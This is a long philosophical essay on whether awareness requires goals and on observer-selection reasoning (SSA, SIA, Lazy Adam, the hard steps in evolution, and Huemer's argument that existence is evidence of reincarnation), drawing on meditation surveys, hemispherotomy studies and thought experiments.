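Gamma and Metzinger used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions people tend to answer in similar ways, and found 12 such groups, or factors. *Validation of the Awareness Atlas* notes that one of them concerns time, effort and desire. Questions can form a factor only if people's answers to them vary, so the respondents must have differed in how much time, effort or desire their experiences involved. Some people's experiences may have been free of desire, but the factor doesn't show that pure awareness is.

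The meditators describe these experiences as being without planning or any thought about what one ought to do. The experiences may still have valence, because another of the factors covers peace, bliss and silence, and bliss feels good. A completely neutral experience would be a better counterexample, but the meditator would have to rely on memory to distinguish neutrality from a faint sense of peace.

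Meditators also tend to know what they are supposed to find. Buddhist teachers encourage their students to let go of craving, so a student might describe an experience as free of desire whether or not some desire remained. The more this happens, the closer the likelihood ratio for such reports is to 1. The survey can't correct for this because its only evidence is what people said afterwards about experiences most of them had hoped to have.

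Another problem is that someone might have no sense of wanting anything because she already has what she wants. Philosophers disagree about whether she still desires it. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker hold that nobody can desire something they believe is already the case, because there would be nothing left to do about it. On this view, a perfectly contented meditator has no desires. Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) objects that her desire for peace would then have to vanish when she became peaceful and reappear from nothing when a noise disturbed her. It compares desire to a magnetic field, which we assume is still there when no compass needle is responding to it.

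If the blog is right, the contented meditator still has a goal, but it may be no more active than Louis's intention to go to Paris. A defender of the current-goal claim would have to show that the goal was affecting her experience even while nothing disturbed her, perhaps by keeping her attention steady. This is plausible for a beginner, who has to keep bringing her mind back, but less so for someone who says that all effort had stopped. The survey therefore adds to the case against the claim, mainly through its many descriptions of wakeful experience without any plans. It leaves open whether all those experiences felt at least slightly good or bad.

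### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

In 2020 Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether there could be "islands of awareness", meaning experiences in brain tissue that receives no information from the outside world and can't affect it. Surgeons may create such islands when they treat severe epilepsy with a hemispherotomy. They cut the connections between a diseased hemisphere and the rest of the brain, but leave the hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply. The patient can use the other hemisphere to describe what they experience, but can't report any experiences in the isolated one.

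Researchers have looked for indirect signs instead. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization*, scanned two children and used a computer program to compare the activity in their isolated hemispheres with brain activity in other patients. It most closely matched that of people in a minimally conscious state, who show only limited and inconsistent signs of awareness.

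Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) published the most recent results in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*. They used scans made between 2011 and 2015 of 26 people who had had the operation and 24 healthy volunteers. They looked for the default-mode network, a set of brain regions that become more active when people remember, daydream or think about the future. These regions were largely undamaged in only eight of the isolated hemispheres, and in those eight their activity still rose and fell together, much as it did in the volunteers. But in healthy brains, activity in some areas outside the network tends to fall when activity inside it rises, and this pattern was significantly weaker in the isolated hemispheres. Bauer and colleagues suggest that if these hemispheres are conscious at all, their level of consciousness may be lower than in normal wakefulness.

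In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) consider the default-mode network necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, noting that it can persist in comas, under general anaesthesia and in deep sleep. Their study, on which Bayne, Seth and Massimini also worked, recorded from ten awake children with scalp electrodes. Surgery disconnected an entire hemisphere in seven of the children and a large part of one in the other three. The second recording took place 7 to 35 months after the operation.

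After surgery, the isolated cortex produced large, slow waves of fewer than two cycles per second. Colombo and colleagues also measured how steeply the signal's strength fell from slow frequencies to fast ones. This fall is usually steeper when people are unconscious, and it became steeper in the isolated cortex of all ten children. In a comparison with recordings from 44 healthy children, the isolated cortex resembled deep sleep, while the connected hemisphere resembled wakefulness.

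We can use likelihood ratios to compare the two kinds of evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the default-mode network is present in every conscious hemisphere and in 80 percent of unconscious ones. Finding it would favour consciousness by a factor of only 1.25. If slow waves like these dominate in 90 percent of unconscious hemispheres and 10 percent of conscious ones, finding them would favour unconsciousness by a factor of 9. If the two signs are independent, finding both is 7.2 times as probable in an unconscious hemisphere as in a conscious one. Someone who started with even odds should then think the hemisphere has about a 12 percent chance of being conscious.

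The true figures are unknown, and the slow waves may be weaker evidence against awareness than they seem, since people sometimes have experiences in deep sleep and under heavy sedation. The isolated cortex also had smaller slow waves than normal sleeping cortex and lacked spindles, short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. It had been diseased before surgery, and recordings made then already resembled light sleep. Colombo and colleagues conclude only that their findings provisionally support the view that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced.

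Bauer and colleagues recommend another test, the perturbational complexity index. Researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex its electrical response is. The response tends to be simpler when people are unconscious. The test wouldn't require the hemisphere to receive any sensation or produce any behaviour.

Even if the test suggested that an isolated hemisphere was aware, the hemisphere might still have goals. It couldn't act, but its experiences might be like dreams, in which we often want and fear things. To rule this out, we would need to know what it was experiencing, which is much harder to find out than whether it was experiencing anything.

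Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire would make it easier to say whether the hemisphere had goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), he holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive a kind of reward-based learning. In humans this learning depends on a dopamine system whose main source cells are in the brainstem, and a hemispherotomy cuts the cortex off from the brainstem. If Schroeder is right, an isolated hemisphere probably has no working desires, and evidence that it was aware would count heavily against the current-goal claim. On theories that link desire to feeling instead, the same evidence would show very little about goals. For now, the recordings neither support nor weaken the claim, because they provide no good evidence that isolated cortex is aware.

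### Creatures that can only watch the weather

All of these cases involve humans, who belong to a kind of animal that has goals, so none of them could refute the kind claim. Strawson's Weather Watchers come closer, though he invented them to make a point about desire. They are intelligent beings, rooted to the ground, who take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions and desires, but they are "constitutionally incapable of any sort of behavior" and aren't even disposed to behave in any way. Strawson stipulates that they are aware.

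According to Strawson, the fact that the Watchers would do something about the weather if they could doesn't show that they are disposed to act. He argues that we can't credit a thing with a disposition just because it would act if it were turned into an agent. Milligan illustrates this with his own disposition to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A pile of the chemicals that make up his body has no such disposition, even though it would applaud if someone arranged it into him.

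Strawson thinks the Watchers still have desires because some weather would please them and some would displease them. If he is right, they have goals in the sense of finding things good or bad, even though they can't plan. They would then be a counterexample to the claim that awareness arises only in kinds of being that can act, but not to the claim that it arises only in kinds of being that have goals.

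Döring and Eker argue that the Watchers have no desires, because a being can't desire something unless it sees some possibility of acting to bring it about. This argument helps anyone who wants to define desire in terms of action. But it is an awkward reply for someone who thinks awareness requires goals, because the Watchers would still think and feel without wanting anything. That person would do better to agree with Strawson, or to say that being pleased by the rain is enough for having a goal.

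In that case, we could take away the pleasure as well. In *Wanting and Affect*, Neil Roughley imagines Disaffected Weather Watchers, who neither act nor feel pleasure or displeasure. They still set standards for the weather and notice whether it meets them. Roughley thinks setting such a standard is the core of wanting, an attitude someone could express by saying "Let it be the case that it rains." He compares the Watchers to an office cleaner who wants to empty a bin because that is the job. The cleaner needn't look forward to doing so or suffer at the sight of a full bin.

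We can also remove the standards that Roughley keeps, leaving creatures that see the weather and have beliefs about it but don't want it to be any particular way.

| Creatures | What they still have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Strawson's Weather Watchers | Pleasure and displeasure at the weather | Any ability to act or plan |
| Roughley's Disaffected Weather Watchers | Standards for the weather | Pleasure and displeasure as well |
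| Bare watchers | Experiences of the weather and beliefs about it | Standards as well |

If bare watchers are possible, the kind claim is false in every sense of "goal" except regulation, which they would still have if they were alive. Roughley gives some reason to think they are possible. He holds that wanting something requires the ability to believe things, but that believing arguably doesn't require the ability to want, so there could be believers that want nothing.

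Defenders can answer in two ways. Bennett and colleagues hold that experiences consist of attraction and repulsion, so they would have to say that the descriptions of bare watchers and of Roughley's creatures are self-contradictory. This answer depends on their theory, and the thought experiment can't settle whether that theory is right. Someone who accepts the argument about justified belief could say instead that a bare watcher can see rain but can't check whether it is really raining, because checking involves trying to get something right. A watcher that can't check could still be conscious.

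Both sides are arguing about what is conceivable, and something can be conceivable without being possible in nature. An insect the size of a whale is easy to imagine, but it couldn't get enough oxygen. It is also hard to see how Weather Watchers could have evolved, since brains use a lot of energy and natural selection can't favour feelings that never affect what an animal does. If the kind claim is about how awareness arises in the actual world, these imagined creatures don't refute it. They are a problem only for someone who holds that awareness without goals is a contradiction, and even that person can question whether we have really imagined awareness without goals.

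A real counterexample must be an aware being with no history of pursuing anything. Bauer and colleagues mention brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, as another possible place to look for islands of awareness. An organoid has never had a body to feed or protect. But its cells carry the genes of an animal that has goals, so a defender could say that it still belongs to the right kind. Critics could reasonably reply that this makes the claim very hard to test. There is also no agreed way to tell whether an organoid is aware. Researchers have checked their markers of consciousness mainly against people who could report their experiences, either at the time or later, and all of those people had goals.

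## If only beings with goals are aware, what follows about other minds?

Suppose that every aware being has goals, since nobody has found one that certainly lacks them. Someone who accepts this and knows that she is aware can conclude that she and every other aware being have goals. It is less clear what she can conclude about intelligent systems in general, because some may not be aware.

### A thousand intelligent systems

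Suppose there are 1,000 intelligent systems, meaning things that can solve a wide range of problems, whether or not they feel anything. One hypothesis is that 900 of them have goals, and the other is that only ten do. Suppose also that every system with goals is aware. This is a simplification, because awareness could require goals even if some systems with goals felt nothing. Ruth, one of the thousand, notices that she is aware and has goals. The table shows how strongly this favours the first hypothesis.

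| How Ruth weighs the evidence | If 900 have goals | If 10 have goals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, comparing herself with aware beings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SSA, comparing herself with all intelligent systems | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 |
| SIA, counting aware beings with goals | 900 | 10 | 90 |

If she started with even odds, a ratio of 90 would make her 99 percent sure that 900 systems have goals, while a ratio of 1 would leave her at 50 percent.

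As in the example of the thousand materials, SSA gives 90 only if Ruth could have been one of the systems without goals. SIA gives 90 because 90 times as many beings are in her position if 900 systems have goals.

SIA and SSA with the wide class agree here only because the total number of systems is 1,000 on both hypotheses. Suppose instead that 900 of 90,000 systems have goals on one hypothesis, and 10 of 1,000 on the other. The proportion is 1 in 100 on both, so SSA with the wide class gives a ratio of 1, but SIA still gives 90.

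In another version of the 1,000-system example, awareness has nothing to do with goals. Half of the systems with goals are aware, and so are half of those without. If 900 systems have goals, 450 of the 500 aware ones do. If ten have goals, only five of the 500 do. The ratio is then 90 even if Ruth compares herself only with aware beings, and the other two methods also give 90.

With the narrow class, then, assuming that awareness requires goals makes Ruth's own case weaker evidence that goals are common, because she was bound to find that she has them. If she could have been aware without goals, she would learn something by finding that she has them, much as people do by finding echolocation on Earth.

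Ruth may not know whether awareness requires goals. Suppose she gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25 percent and compares herself with aware beings.

| Combination | Chance that an aware being has goals | Probability after Ruth finds that she has goals |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness requires goals, and 900 systems have them | 1 | 34.4% |
| Awareness requires goals, and 10 systems have them | 1 | 34.4% |
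| Awareness is independent of goals, and 900 systems have them | 0.9 | 30.9% |
| Awareness is independent of goals, and 10 systems have them | 0.01 | 0.3% |

She should now be 65 percent sure that 900 systems have goals and 69 percent sure that awareness requires goals. The 69 percent figure comes from the same kind of reasoning as the argument that bats feel nothing, so anyone who rejects that argument should be wary of this figure.

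Ruth might defend the narrow class by saying that a system without goals could never ask her question, since weighing evidence seems to involve trying to get something right. As with bats, this reply doesn't settle the matter, which depends on whether she could have been one of those systems.

### From aware minds to intelligent systems

Even if every aware mind has goals, it does not follow that every intelligent system has goals, unless every intelligent system is aware. Suppose only ten of a thousand intelligent systems have goals. Any aware minds among the thousand must then be among those ten, and the other 990 systems are intelligent but have no goals. The two claims are easy to confuse because the intelligent beings we know best are people, who have intelligence, awareness and goals together.

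Suppose Ruth comes across another of the thousand systems. If she knows that it is aware, she can be certain that it has goals. If she knows only that it is intelligent, she should put the probability that it has goals at about 89 percent if her own case favoured the 900 hypothesis by a factor of 90, and at about 45 percent if her case favoured neither hypothesis. If she learns that the system has no goals, she can conclude that it isn't aware.

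Without the simplifying assumption, Ruth can't infer that a system is aware from the fact that it has goals. Dropping the assumption can also change what her own case shows. Suppose that on one hypothesis 900 systems have goals but only ten of them are aware, and on the other ten systems have goals and all ten are aware. Both hypotheses then include ten aware beings with goals, so every method in the first table gives a ratio of 1. Ruth's existence could at most show that there are many beings like her. To learn how many systems have goals, she would also need to know what proportion of them are aware.

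### Was intelligence easy to evolve?

Shulman and Bostrom examined a similar step in an argument about artificial intelligence. Hans Moravec and David Chalmers had argued that since a blind process like evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it before long. This assumes that intelligence wasn't extremely hard to evolve. Because of the selection effect, the fact that it evolved here isn't enough to show this.

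SIA makes it almost certain that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve, but Shulman and Bostrom thought many people would object to settling the question while barely looking at the evidence. They therefore asked what someone using SSA could learn from the history of life, and looked for facts that observers wouldn't necessarily find.

The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants are also clever, and their lines separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago. Human observers could have existed even if none of these animals were intelligent, so the animals' abilities are evidence that it isn't exceedingly hard for a fairly complex mind to evolve from a simple nervous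 system.

This evidence has limits. Nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, and all these animals inherited theirs, so the unlikely step could have happened before their lineages split. An octopus's brain might also be of a kind that evolution could never have developed to human-level intelligence. No other species has reached that level, but this doesn't show that the last steps are hard, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. Humans have driven many species to extinction and taken over the role of dominant tool user.

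Evidence about goals has similar limits. Octopuses and crows both have goals, but their common ancestor presumably did too, and evolution favours animals that have them. So these animals are poor evidence about whether intelligent systems that didn't evolve would have goals.

The timing of our evolution provides a different kind of evidence. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from Robin Hanson in which people have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. In the successful attempts, a lock that would normally take a million years to pick takes about as long as one that would normally take ten hours. The time spent on each lock therefore can't show how hard the hardest locks were, but the finishing time is evidence of how many hard locks there were, because with more of them, people who succeed tend to finish closer to the end of the hour.

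Suppose intelligence requires *n* hard steps in a fixed order, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among planets where all the steps happen in time, the proportion that finish within a fraction *x* of the habitable period is approximately

x^n

Earth may stay habitable for 5.5 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain, so *x* is 0.8. If there were seven hard steps, 21 percent of successful planets would have finished this early. With 20 steps, only about 1 percent would have, and with a hundred, almost none. So our ancestors may have needed extraordinary luck a few times, but probably not hundreds of times.

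Brandon Carter used the same timescales to argue that intelligence is rare. If intelligence usually evolved in much less time than a planet stays habitable, we would expect to have appeared earlier. If it usually needs much longer, the few planets where it evolves in time would still look like ours. Carter saw no prior reason to expect the usual time to be close to the habitable period, so he concluded that it is probably much longer. This is evidence against intelligence evolving very easily, even though the octopuses are evidence against some of the ways it could have been hard.

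### Does having a goal settle which goals to have?

Even if every aware being has some goal, there may be no single goal they all have, just as people all have birthdays but don't all share the same one.

Constitutivist philosophers think that all agents share an aim, because having it is part of acting. Christine Korsgaard thinks that people constitute themselves as agents by acting. David Velleman thinks that people aim to understand themselves by doing what makes sense to them. Constitutivists hope to use such an aim to derive norms that apply to every agent, whatever else the agent wants. They use "agent" to mean someone who can act for reasons, and ask for and give them, which is much more than a newborn can do.

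Games seem to work similarly. A chess player who asks why she should avoid being checkmated hasn't understood the game. But *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) points out that if the building is about to collapse, she should leave, whatever the best chess move is.

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, argued that agency has the same limitation. He imagined a "shmagent", a being as similar to an agent as possible but without the aim that agency requires. When constitutivists tell the shmagent that he doesn't count as an agent, he answers, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like", and asks why he should be an agent. If he has a reason to be one, it doesn't come from the aim of agency, so constitutivists haven't explained where all reasons come from. If he has no such reason, he can ignore their norms.

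The usual reply is that nobody can opt out of agency. Ferrero (2009) argues in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* that people can stop playing chess and ask whether it was worth playing, but can't suspend their agency while asking whether to be agents, because asking for reasons is itself something agents do. Even someone who decides to go to sleep has to weigh the reasons and take the necessary steps. Ferrero accepts that there could be beings with no interest in agency, such as Strawson's Weather Watchers. But he thinks such beings can't challenge constitutivism, and that if one happened to make the sounds of the shmagent's speech, this would matter no more than a parrot reciting it.

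The Weather Watchers could still be aware, as Strawson stipulates. If being pleased by rain is enough for having a goal, they would fit the claim that awareness requires goals, even though they are not agents in Ferrero's sense. So norms derived from agency might not apply to every aware being, even if Ferrero's reply succeeds.

Enoch answered his critics in *Shmagency Revisited*, a chapter of *New Waves in Metaethics* (2011). He argued that it doesn't matter whether a shmagent could exist to make the objection. A philosopher who publishes a paper arguing that philosophers shouldn't write papers is being inconsistent, but anyone who writes papers still has to answer her arguments. Enoch also describes himself as a grudging patriot, moved by his country's anthem and sports teams though he thinks patriotism is unjustified. Even if he can't stop caring about them, it doesn't follow that he should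 care.

The observer-selection argument is a good answer to the claim that nobody can opt out of agency. Everyone who asks whether to be an agent already is one because only agents can ask, so this doesn't show that the aim of agency is worth having.

Silverstein defends constitutivism without claiming that agency is inescapable. He compares being an agent to being in an office. He has to do something in the office, such as stand up, in order to leave, but he isn't trapped there. Similarly, people stop being agents whenever they fall asleep. An agent can sensibly ask whether to remain one, and the norms of agency may well give them reason to stop, for example by having a general anaesthetic. But Silverstein thinks that non-agents have no reasons to do anything, because reasons exist only for beings that can act on them. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what reasons a squirrel has for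 what it does, and the shmagent's question makes no sense either.

*New Shmagency Worries* (2019) argues that constitutivists have overlooked shmagents who are already outside agency and are considering whether to enter it. Silverstein would deny that they can consider this, because considering reasons for action requires agency.

His defence still leaves a gap, because even if only agents can have reasons, it doesn't follow that the aim of agency determines what those reasons are. Similarly, only people who can read can follow a written recipe, but their ability to read doesn't determine the ingredients. Silverstein tries to close the gap by saying that to be a reason is just to be suitably related to the aim of agency. Enoch accepts that an explanation of this kind might escape his objection, but says that somebody still has to develop and defend it. If they succeed, it won't matter whether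 anyone has a reason to be an agent. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* also argues that agency could give agents reasons for acting even if they had no reason to be agents.

Constitutivists would then still have to say what the aim of agency is. Enoch points out that the more they include in this aim, the less plausible it is that every agent has it. For example, he can play chess with his daughter without caring who wins, and he still seems to be really playing. But if they include less, they can derive fewer norms. The same problem arises for anyone who tries to predict what an unfamiliar aware being wants. It is fairly plausible that every aware being finds some states better than others, but this would be true even of a creature that cared only about keeping warm. To find out what else a being wanted, we would have to watch what it did.

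## When does an observer-selection argument prove too much?

To show that an argument proves too much, a critic applies its form to a different subject. If equally good premises then lead to a false or absurd conclusion, the form is unreliable, and the original conclusion needs other support. The critic doesn't have to find the faulty step or show that the original conclusion is false.

### The perfect island

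In the classic example, from the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury defined God as a being than which nothing greater can be conceived. He argued that even someone who denies that God exists has such a being in mind, and that a being is greater if it exists in reality than if it exists only in the mind. So if God existed only in the mind, we could conceive of something greater, which the definition rules out. Anselm concluded that God exists in reality.

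A monk named Gaunilo replied by describing an island more excellent than every other land. We can have this island in mind too, and it would be more excellent if it existed in reality, so by Anselm's reasoning it must exist. This argument wouldn't convince anyone that the island is real, which gives us a reason to think Anselm's reasoning is flawed, but Gaunilo didn't identify the flaw. About seven hundred years later, Immanuel Kant proposed that the mistake was to treat existence as a further property that could make a thing greater.

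Someone who faces an objection like Gaunilo's can accept the new conclusion, find a relevant difference between the two subjects, or restrict the principle so that it doesn't cover the new subject. Anselm's defenders usually look for a difference. They say that an island could always have one more beach, so the idea of a greatest conceivable island makes no sense, whereas knowledge and power may have a maximum. This difference is relevant because the argument assumes from the start that we have a coherent idea in mind. A restriction needs an independent reason. If Anselm had excluded islands only to avoid Gaunilo's objection, we would have had no more reason to trust his argument than before.

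Writers on observers have used all of these replies. Carlsmith accepts the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion, though he doesn't like it. People who think reasoning requires norms answered the comparison between cats and rocks by pointing out that attributing beliefs to a rock explains nothing. Schwitzgebel and Pober restricted their Copernican principle to special properties to avoid ten-fingered boulders. Some people who reject the argument about ants and bats restrict the reference class to beings that can ask the question.

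A parallel argument is a fair test of a probabilistic argument only if it matches the original's priors as well as its form. The president's conclusion that only she is conscious doesn't discredit the argument about bats, because her hypothesis deserves a far lower prior than the one about bats.

### Lazy Adam

In 2001 Nick Bostrom described a case that tests the self-sampling assumption (SSA) in this way. Adam and Eve are the only people who have ever lived, and they know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve firmly resolve that unless a wounded deer limps past their cave, they will have a child by a method that can't fail. He then rests and waits, expecting the deer to come.

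Suppose a wounded deer passes the cave on one morning in 10,000. If one comes today, the couple will stay childless, and if none comes, 10 billion people will eventually have lived. If the reference class is all humans, Adam's probability of being one of the first two people is 1 if the deer comes and 1 in 5 billion if it doesn't. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 by 5 billion gives odds of about 500,000 to 1 that the deer will come. The Doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to catastrophes such as an asteroid impact. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the odds stay at 1 to 9,999, because there is one Adam whether or not the deer comes.

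Bostrom accepted that Adam should expect the deer, but denied that the plan attracts deer through any strange kind of causation. The plan makes the number of people depend on whether a deer comes, and Adam thinks his early birth is evidence about that number. A falling barometer similarly gives people reason to expect a storm without causing one. But the barometer falls because of the low pressure that brings the storm, and nothing like this connects Adam's early birth to a deer that may not have been wounded yet.

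Bostrom also said that probabilistic reasoning is bound to mislead some people in unusual circumstances. Matthew Adelstein replies in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) that the problem is the unreasonable expectation SSA gives Adam, not the chance that he turns out to be wrong. We would likewise reject a theory of probability on which people who feel lucky should give heads a 90 percent chance, because that expectation is unreasonable.

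Ćirković suggested a different defence, comparing the case to time travel. Someone who goes back to kill their own grandfather must fail somehow, and perhaps Adam should likewise expect his plan to fail in some ordinary way, such as never having the child. Adelstein answers with a case in which no ordinary failure is likely. A bomb will destroy the world only if a machine picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50. Humanity faces few other dangers, so the most likely way for it to end early is for the machine to pick 47, and someone who expects an early end should expect that number. Adelstein also finds it odd that a couple should doubt they will have a child merely because they would have many descendants if they did.

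### Can a good rule mislead a few people?

Brewer and colleagues have to defend the same kind of reasoning, because full indexical conditioning (FIC) also favours small populations. They compare its unlucky users to a statistician with unlucky data. If a quantity has a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a hundred measurements of it could still average 10, though this is extremely improbable. The statistician would calculate correctly and end up with a false belief, but this wouldn't refute the method. Brewer and colleagues add that anyone who thinks such data are more likely than the model implies should change the model.

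We can check whether this helps Adam by using their own description of FIC. They say it gives the same answers as a program that simulates a universe, picks one of the resulting beings at random and prints that being's details. Suppose someone runs the program on Adam's situation 50 trillion times.

| | Deer comes | No deer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated universes | 5 billion | about 50 trillion |
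| Printouts that describe Adam or Eve | 5 billion | about 10,000 |
| Adams waiting for a deer | 5 billion | about 50 trillion |

A programmer who receives a printout describing Adam should be almost certain that the deer came, because for every such printout from a run without the deer, there are 500,000 from runs with it. But if all the Adams expect a deer, only one in 10,000 will be right. The programmer's evidence differs from Adam's because every run has an Adam, but prints the details of only one being. FIC gives Adam the programmer's answer by treating him as though he had been selected for a printout, but he has no evidence that he was.

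A defender can reply that there is only one Adam, so counting 50 trillion of them makes no sense. This reply is weaker here than it was for the Doomsday argument, because Adam's figure for the deer is a frequency that somebody could check by counting mornings, while the 1 percent prior for a short human future was a judgement of plausibility.

The appeal to bad luck works best for people who can't tell that they are unlucky. Someone from Monaco who thinks Monaco probably has more people than the United States is wrong, but most people who reason the same way live in large countries and are right, and the person from Monaco can't know that they are an exception. Adam knows he is an exception because he knows he is one of the first two people, so the reasoning's success among his descendants gives him no reason to trust it.

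The last woman alive would also be in an extreme position, but Brewer and colleagues point out that she could hardly know this, because she would have to search the whole Earth for other survivors. She would know that she had survived, which is some evidence that many other people had too. If she did learn that she was the last, her other evidence about past populations would protect her from a serious mistake, but that doesn't show that the rule would have been right if she had known nothing else.

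### Does any rival to self-indication avoid the deer?

Adelstein argues that every alternative to SIA leads to conclusions like Adam's. As in the Doomsday argument, learning that one was born early is evidence for a small total population. He thinks only SIA can cancel this effect, because it favours a large total before one learns when one was born.

One response is to exclude future people from the reference class. This seems arbitrary to Adelstein, who tests it with an Adam who wakes up not knowing who he is or what year it is. This Adam assigns a 50 percent probability to the first human never having descendants and 50 percent to the total number of humans reaching 10 billion. A voice then tells him that he is the first human. If he updates in the usual way, he becomes almost certain that he won't have descendants. If God then promised him billions of descendants unless 20 fair coins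 all landed heads, he should expect 20 heads.

He could refuse to update and stay at 50 percent, as Bostrom allows the man who sees his black beard to do. But he could then predict how his confidence would change. Before the voice speaks, he thinks there is about a 50 percent chance of hearing that he isn't the first, which would make him certain that the total is large. Otherwise he will stay at 50 percent. On average, his confidence in the large total will therefore rise to 75 percent, and if he knows this in advance, it should already be higher than 50 percent.

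This is a strong argument against an Adam who was once ignorant. But the original Adam may always have known that he came first, in which case he never had to update. Someone who restricts the reference class can deny that Adam must reason as though he had once been ignorant. Neal's full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) also avoids the conclusion that Adam should expect a deer, because someone with his memories exists whether or not one comes. Adelstein's title is a little stronger than his argument, though he can count FNC as support because it usually agrees with SIA.

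SIA also has surprising results. A five-card poker hand is a royal flush about once in 650,000 deals. Suppose a hand was dealt a century ago, and a royal flush would have led to a million times as many people in our position as any other hand. Under SIA, we should be 61 percent sure that the hand was a royal flush. Adelstein accepts this. He says we often infer improbable past events from their effects, and our existence would be one of the flush's effects. He argues that a future event can't have caused evidence we already have, so its probability shouldn't depend on its consequences.

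That is a relevant difference between the poker hand and the deer, and the woman who reasons about her parents' contraceptives shows that inferences to the past can be sound. But a defender of SSA denies that only past events can matter, because under SSA the number of people still to come affects how likely anyone was to be this early. Adelstein answers that SSA does badly with the past as well. If archaeologists dug up good evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric people just like us, someone using SSA would have to conclude that their data were probably wrong, because we would then be surprisingly late.

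### Is being alive now evidence of reincarnation?

In *Existence Is Evidence of Immortality* (2021), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that if the past is infinite, we have all lived before and will live again. He finds a beginning of time as hard to conceive as an edge of space, and notes that some cosmologists have proposed an endless series of big bangs. He also relies on a theorem of Henri Poincaré, which implies that a physical system confined to a limited range of states will keep returning almost exactly to earlier ones. Two particles that fly apart for ever never return to an earlier state, but Huemer thinks a universe with an infinite past would probably repeat itself. If it did, someone almost exactly like you would live again infinitely many times.

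Theories of persons differ on whether any of these people could be *you*. Huemer calls a theory "Permissive" if it allows this and "Restrictive" if it doesn't, for example because it requires a person to follow an unbroken path through space and time. Suppose that, on a Restrictive theory, the probability that you would be alive in this century was 1 percent. Nothing makes this century likelier than earlier ones, so each of those must have had at least a 1 percent chance too. Since you can live only once on such a theory, the chances add up, and for the last 200 centuries they would come to at least 200 percent, which is impossible. If the past is infinite, any other figure above zero would also add up to more than 100 percent over enough centuries, so the probability must be zero. On a Permissive theory it is higher than zero. Huemer concludes that if the past is infinite, the fact that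 you are alive now refutes every Restrictive theory.

The reasoning about centuries is meant to hold for any event that can happen only once, so we can test it on a painting. Huemer accepts that under our usual conventions, an exact copy of a destroyed object isn't the same object, so Leonardo's *Mona Lisa* can come into existence only once. By the same reasoning, if the past is infinite, the probability that this would happen within the last thousand years is zero. But it did happen, so the past must be finite. The existence of one painting would then settle a question that cosmologists are still investigating, and it would rule out the infinite past that Huemer's argument needs.

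He could answer that paintings can recur as well. But whether to call a copy the same painting seems to be a choice of words, which no evidence about the past could settle. He also stresses that evidence about oneself is indexical, but "this painting exists now" is indexical too, so this isn't a relevant difference.

*Immortal Beauty* (Jäger, 2021) explains where the argument goes wrong. Suppose a lottery with 100 tickets has either one winner or ten. The organiser picks a winning ticket at random and announces that it is number 34. Ticket 34 was ten times as likely to win if there were ten winners, but if it did win, it was then only a tenth as likely to be the one he announced. The announcement therefore favours neither hypothesis.

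Jäger applies this to a universe that lasts 100 centuries, in which a person lives in either one century or ten. The person learns both that they are alive in a particular century and that it is now that century.

| | One life | Ten lives |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being alive in that century | 1/100 | 1/10 |
| Probability that it is now that century, given the first fact | 1 | 1/10 |
| Both together | 1/100 | 1/100 |

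In an infinite universe, both totals are zero, so being alive now still doesn't favour many lives. It would be different if a time traveller had a list of everyone alive in each century, picked a century at random and found your name. That search could have failed, whereas people who check whether they are alive now always find that they are. The painting is similar, since we chose it as an example only because it exists.

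McCutcheon rejects Huemer's argument for a different reason in *Existence Is Not Evidence for Immortality*. The sentence "this person exists in this century" is true whenever anyone says it, so from the speaker's point of view it was certain to be true on either kind of theory. Huemer replies that although people can never find that they don't exist, their existence is still evidence that their parents weren't infertile. McCutcheon agrees about the parents, because a claim about "my parents" depends on who is speaking, and only people whose parents were fertile are around to make it. But a theory of persons doesn't depend on who is speaking, so McCutcheon thinks this sort of selection doesn't affect its probability.

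One of McCutcheon's examples shows how much this distinction can matter. A process produces a stream of letters, and the universe's only conscious being wakes whenever a C appears, sees the next letter and then forgets it. On theory A, one letter in a thousand is a C, and an E follows a third of the time. On theory B, one letter in a million is a C, and an E follows two thirds of the time. The being now sees an E. McCutcheon favours theory B by two to one, because Es make up twice as large a share of what the being sees on that theory. SIA would favour theory A by 500 to one, because over any long period the being would have 500 times as many moments of seeing an E if theory A were true.

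If this is right, it also answers the presumptuous philosopher objection. But McCutcheon allows selection to affect the probability of a coin toss that decides how many people exist, and it isn't clear why a law of nature with the same consequences should be treated differently. McCutcheon notes that Bostrom found it hard to see a relevant difference, and Carlsmith couldn't see one either. Jäger's explanation doesn't depend on this distinction, so it is the safer reply to Huemer.

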